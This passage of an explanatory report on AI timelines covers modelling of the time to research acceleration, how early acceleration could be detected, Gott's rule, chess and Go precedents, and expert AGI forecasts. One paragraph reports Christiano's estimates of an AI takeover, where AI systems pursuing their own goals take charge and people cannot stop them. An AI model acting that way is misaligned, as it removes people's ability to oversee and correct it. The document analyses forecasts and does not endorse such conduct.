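In this model, the uncertainty in a forecast shrinks in months as the event approaches, but not as a proportion of the time left, even if the forecaster knows every parameter. After each discovery, the process restarts from the same position but runs faster, so the distribution of the time left has the same shape on a shorter scale. With twofold discoveries, the 90% range always runs from 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. That is 10 to 32 months when a doubling takes 4.5 months, and 2 to 7 months when it takes one month.

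Waiting for a clearer forecast before preparing is therefore risky. Suppose a safety measure takes 12 months to put in place and must have a 95% chance of being ready before the divergence. With twofold discoveries, work has to begin while a doubling still takes at least 5.6 months. The example starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so it would already be too late to begin.

Forecasters don't know the parameters either, which adds a different kind of uncertainty. One published estimate gives r a 90% range from 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to that range and found a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to divergence is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance it takes more than five years and a 7% chance it takes more than ten.

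The long tail comes from values of r barely above 1. The time to divergence is inversely proportional to r − 1, so it exceeds five years only if r is between 1 and about 1.11, and ten years only if r is between 1 and about 1.05. The second range is half as wide and has about half the probability. Each further doubling of the time roughly halves the probability again. This decline is slow enough to make the average time infinite, so the median is much more informative.

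The probability of no divergence within five years is 37%, including the 26% chance that r is 1 or less. The same distribution gives a median of 17 months if r is above 1, but a forecaster who quoted only that median would leave out that 37% chance.

### How early could anyone detect acceleration?

The last two columns of the table describe the best case for someone watching for acceleration. This imaginary observer sees every discovery and the moment it arrives. They know the original pace and exactly how much each discovery would speed up the next one if progress were accelerating. They decide once, after a fixed number of discoveries, whether the pace is steady or has been accelerating from the start. Li and colleagues calculated how many discoveries they need to keep the chance of either mistake at 5% or less. When each discovery has a small effect,

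discoveries needed ≈ 3.2 ÷ (speed-up per discovery)^(2/3)

Here the speed-up is the natural logarithm of how many times faster the next discovery comes. The power of two-thirds arises because later discoveries carry more evidence. After k discoveries, the pace has shifted by k steps, and the evidence from the next waiting time grows with k². The total evidence from n discoveries therefore grows with n³. If each discovery gave an eighth of the speed-up, the observer would need only four times as many discoveries.

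With discoveries of 1%, the observer can decide after about 6.6 months, when most of the time to divergence still remains. With twofold discoveries, the observer can decide after about 17 months, and with tenfold discoveries, only about eight days before divergence on average. Large discoveries therefore make the date harder to predict and the acceleration harder to notice in time.

Real observers have a harder task because they see papers, experiments and model releases, and have to estimate the original pace. Li and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that not knowing this pace would raise the number of discoveries needed by about 59%. Checking after every discovery would also raise the false alarm rate above the 5% allowed.

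This limit applies to any summary of the same record of discoveries, but other information might overcome it. For example, METR's interviews and internal data at Anthropic show how researchers use AI as well as how often models improve. Regular access of this kind would be useful because confirming a change of speed from published horizons would take many months.

### What the window's age suggests

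One rough check on these calculations uses only how long the window has already lasted, not the trend. Under a rule the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed in 1993, if the present is a random moment in the window, there is a 50% chance that it falls in the middle half, when between a quarter and three-quarters of the window has passed. The time left would then be between one-third and three times the time elapsed.

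Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model with a one-hour horizon, in February 2025. If the window opened then, it is about 22 months old, so it has a 50% chance of lasting between 7 and 66 more months. The median is 22 more months, as in Lindy's law, which is the same formula. The calculation from doubling times gave a median of 16 months and a 50% range of only 11 to 22.

The physicist Carlton Caves raised the main objection, that the rule suits only someone who knows nothing else about how long such things last. For a person aged 100, it gives an even chance of living to 200. Forecasters know a good deal about the window, including that agents have already covered 5.3 of the 11 doublings from an hour to a work-year.

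The present isn't a random moment either, because people began to ask about the window when agents became useful. The rule's estimate also depends on when the window opened. If it opened in September 2026, when OpenAI judged that it had built a "research intern", Gott's rule gives a 50% range of one to nine months. The rule is a good reason to allow for a window much longer than the trend implies, but forecasters shouldn't use it to set the middle of the forecast.

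### How long did it take in chess and Go?

Chess offers another comparison, because the dates when machines passed each level of human play are well known. The program Mac Hack VI beat an amateur in a tournament in 1967. Belle reached master level in 1983, Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, and IBM's Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The window lasted 30 years if a program becomes useful when it can compete with an amateur, or 14 years if it has to play like a master.

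In Go, the program MoGo beat a professional in 2008 with a handicap of nine stones, a very large head start. DeepMind's AlphaGo first beat a professional on equal terms in October 2015, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world. The window lasted almost nine years if it opened with MoGo's win, or 19 months if it opened with AlphaGo's 2015 win.

Measured by whether a person still adds something, the chess window lasted at least eight years after Deep Blue's victory. In 2005, two amateurs using ordinary computers won a tournament in which people and machines could team up, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers.

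Chess and Go are a weak guide to agents. Games have fixed rules and unambiguous results, which makes them easier to automate than research and suggests a longer window for agents. But chess and Go programs attracted far less money and computing power than agents do now, which suggests a shorter one. AlphaGo's quick rise came after DeepMind gave Go much more of both. With only two games, the comparison mainly shows that the window's measured length can change from months to decades depending on the threshold chosen for its opening.

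### What experts now expect

Experts usually forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and their dates differ by decades. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people across a broad range of mental work.

In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to a report on Digg. He defines minimal AGI as AI that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis's definition is stricter and requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing for it by training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity.

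Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026) in the interview *Paul Christiano* that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. He was speaking as a private citizen. He meant systems much better than people at almost everything, which would end the window by any of the usual thresholds. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, the median arrival date would be in mid-2028.

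His better-known figures are for an AI takeover. He puts the chance at about 10% in the coming year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% within three years if companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can't stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Superintelligence could arrive without a takeover, so these percentages are not forecasts of when the window will close.

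A much larger group expects a longer wait. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as those professionals.

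| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | AI that matches a typical person | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Christiano | AI much better than people at almost everything | about 33% by November 2027, without a slowdown |
| Panel of experts | AI that beats top professionals in every desk job | median 2050, if before 2100 |
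| Panel of superforecasters | the same | median 2047, if before 2100 |

The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% conditional chance for 2050 gives a 40% chance of AGI by then. The experts' conditional chance of 25% by 2039 likewise becomes 20%. These figures are rough because the medians being multiplied may come from different people, but they put the experts' unconditional median between 2050 and 2065.

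### How much do definitions explain?

Definitions can move a forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116. Even with a fixed definition, the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years.

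The difference between Legg and the panel is partly of this kind. An AI that matches a typical person would still be worse than a very good lawyer or engineer at their work. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform such people in every desk job, so falling short in just one occupation would delay the date.

But different definitions can't explain why Christiano's forecast is so much earlier than the panel's. He describes a more capable system, yet gives it a higher chance of existing by late 2027 than the median expert gives the panel's AGI by 2039. The panel also requires a commercial product at a limited price and agreement among its members, but meeting these conditions would hardly take a decade once such a system existed.

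The panel's forecasts of time horizons show the same disagreement, even though the definition is unambiguous. When the survey began, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling every seven months. At that rate, horizons would reach eight hours around September 2027. But the median expert's date for an even chance of reaching eight hours was 2030. Unless the two medians come from very different sets of answers, the experts expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. The median superforecaster expected eight hours by 2028.

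Timing also explains part of the gap. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic, and Constantin reports that Christiano cited both as reasons for changing his view. The AI Futures Project's November forecast also relied on METR's assessment, so that forecast and Christiano's new view are not independent evidence.

Recent track records favour the shorter forecasts, but not strongly enough to adopt them outright. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected much less progress than occurred, AI experts somewhat less and company leaders slightly more. Todd corrects for the leaders' optimism by assuming that what they expect in six months will take six to 18. Applying the same correction to Hassabis's forecast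 gives a range from late 2028 to late 2035. But the correction is based on short-range forecasts over a short period, and leaders of AI companies have a commercial interest in sounding optimistic.

No one has a track record of forecasting this event. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field lacks resolved forecasts that could show whose probabilities to trust. They also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

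A forecaster can allow for this disagreement by widening the range. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for about half the variation in the panel's forecasts. One expert's range reflects only about half the total variance, and doubling the variance makes a range 1.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale. An expert who gave the window 25 to 65 months should therefore widen that to about 20 to 79 months.
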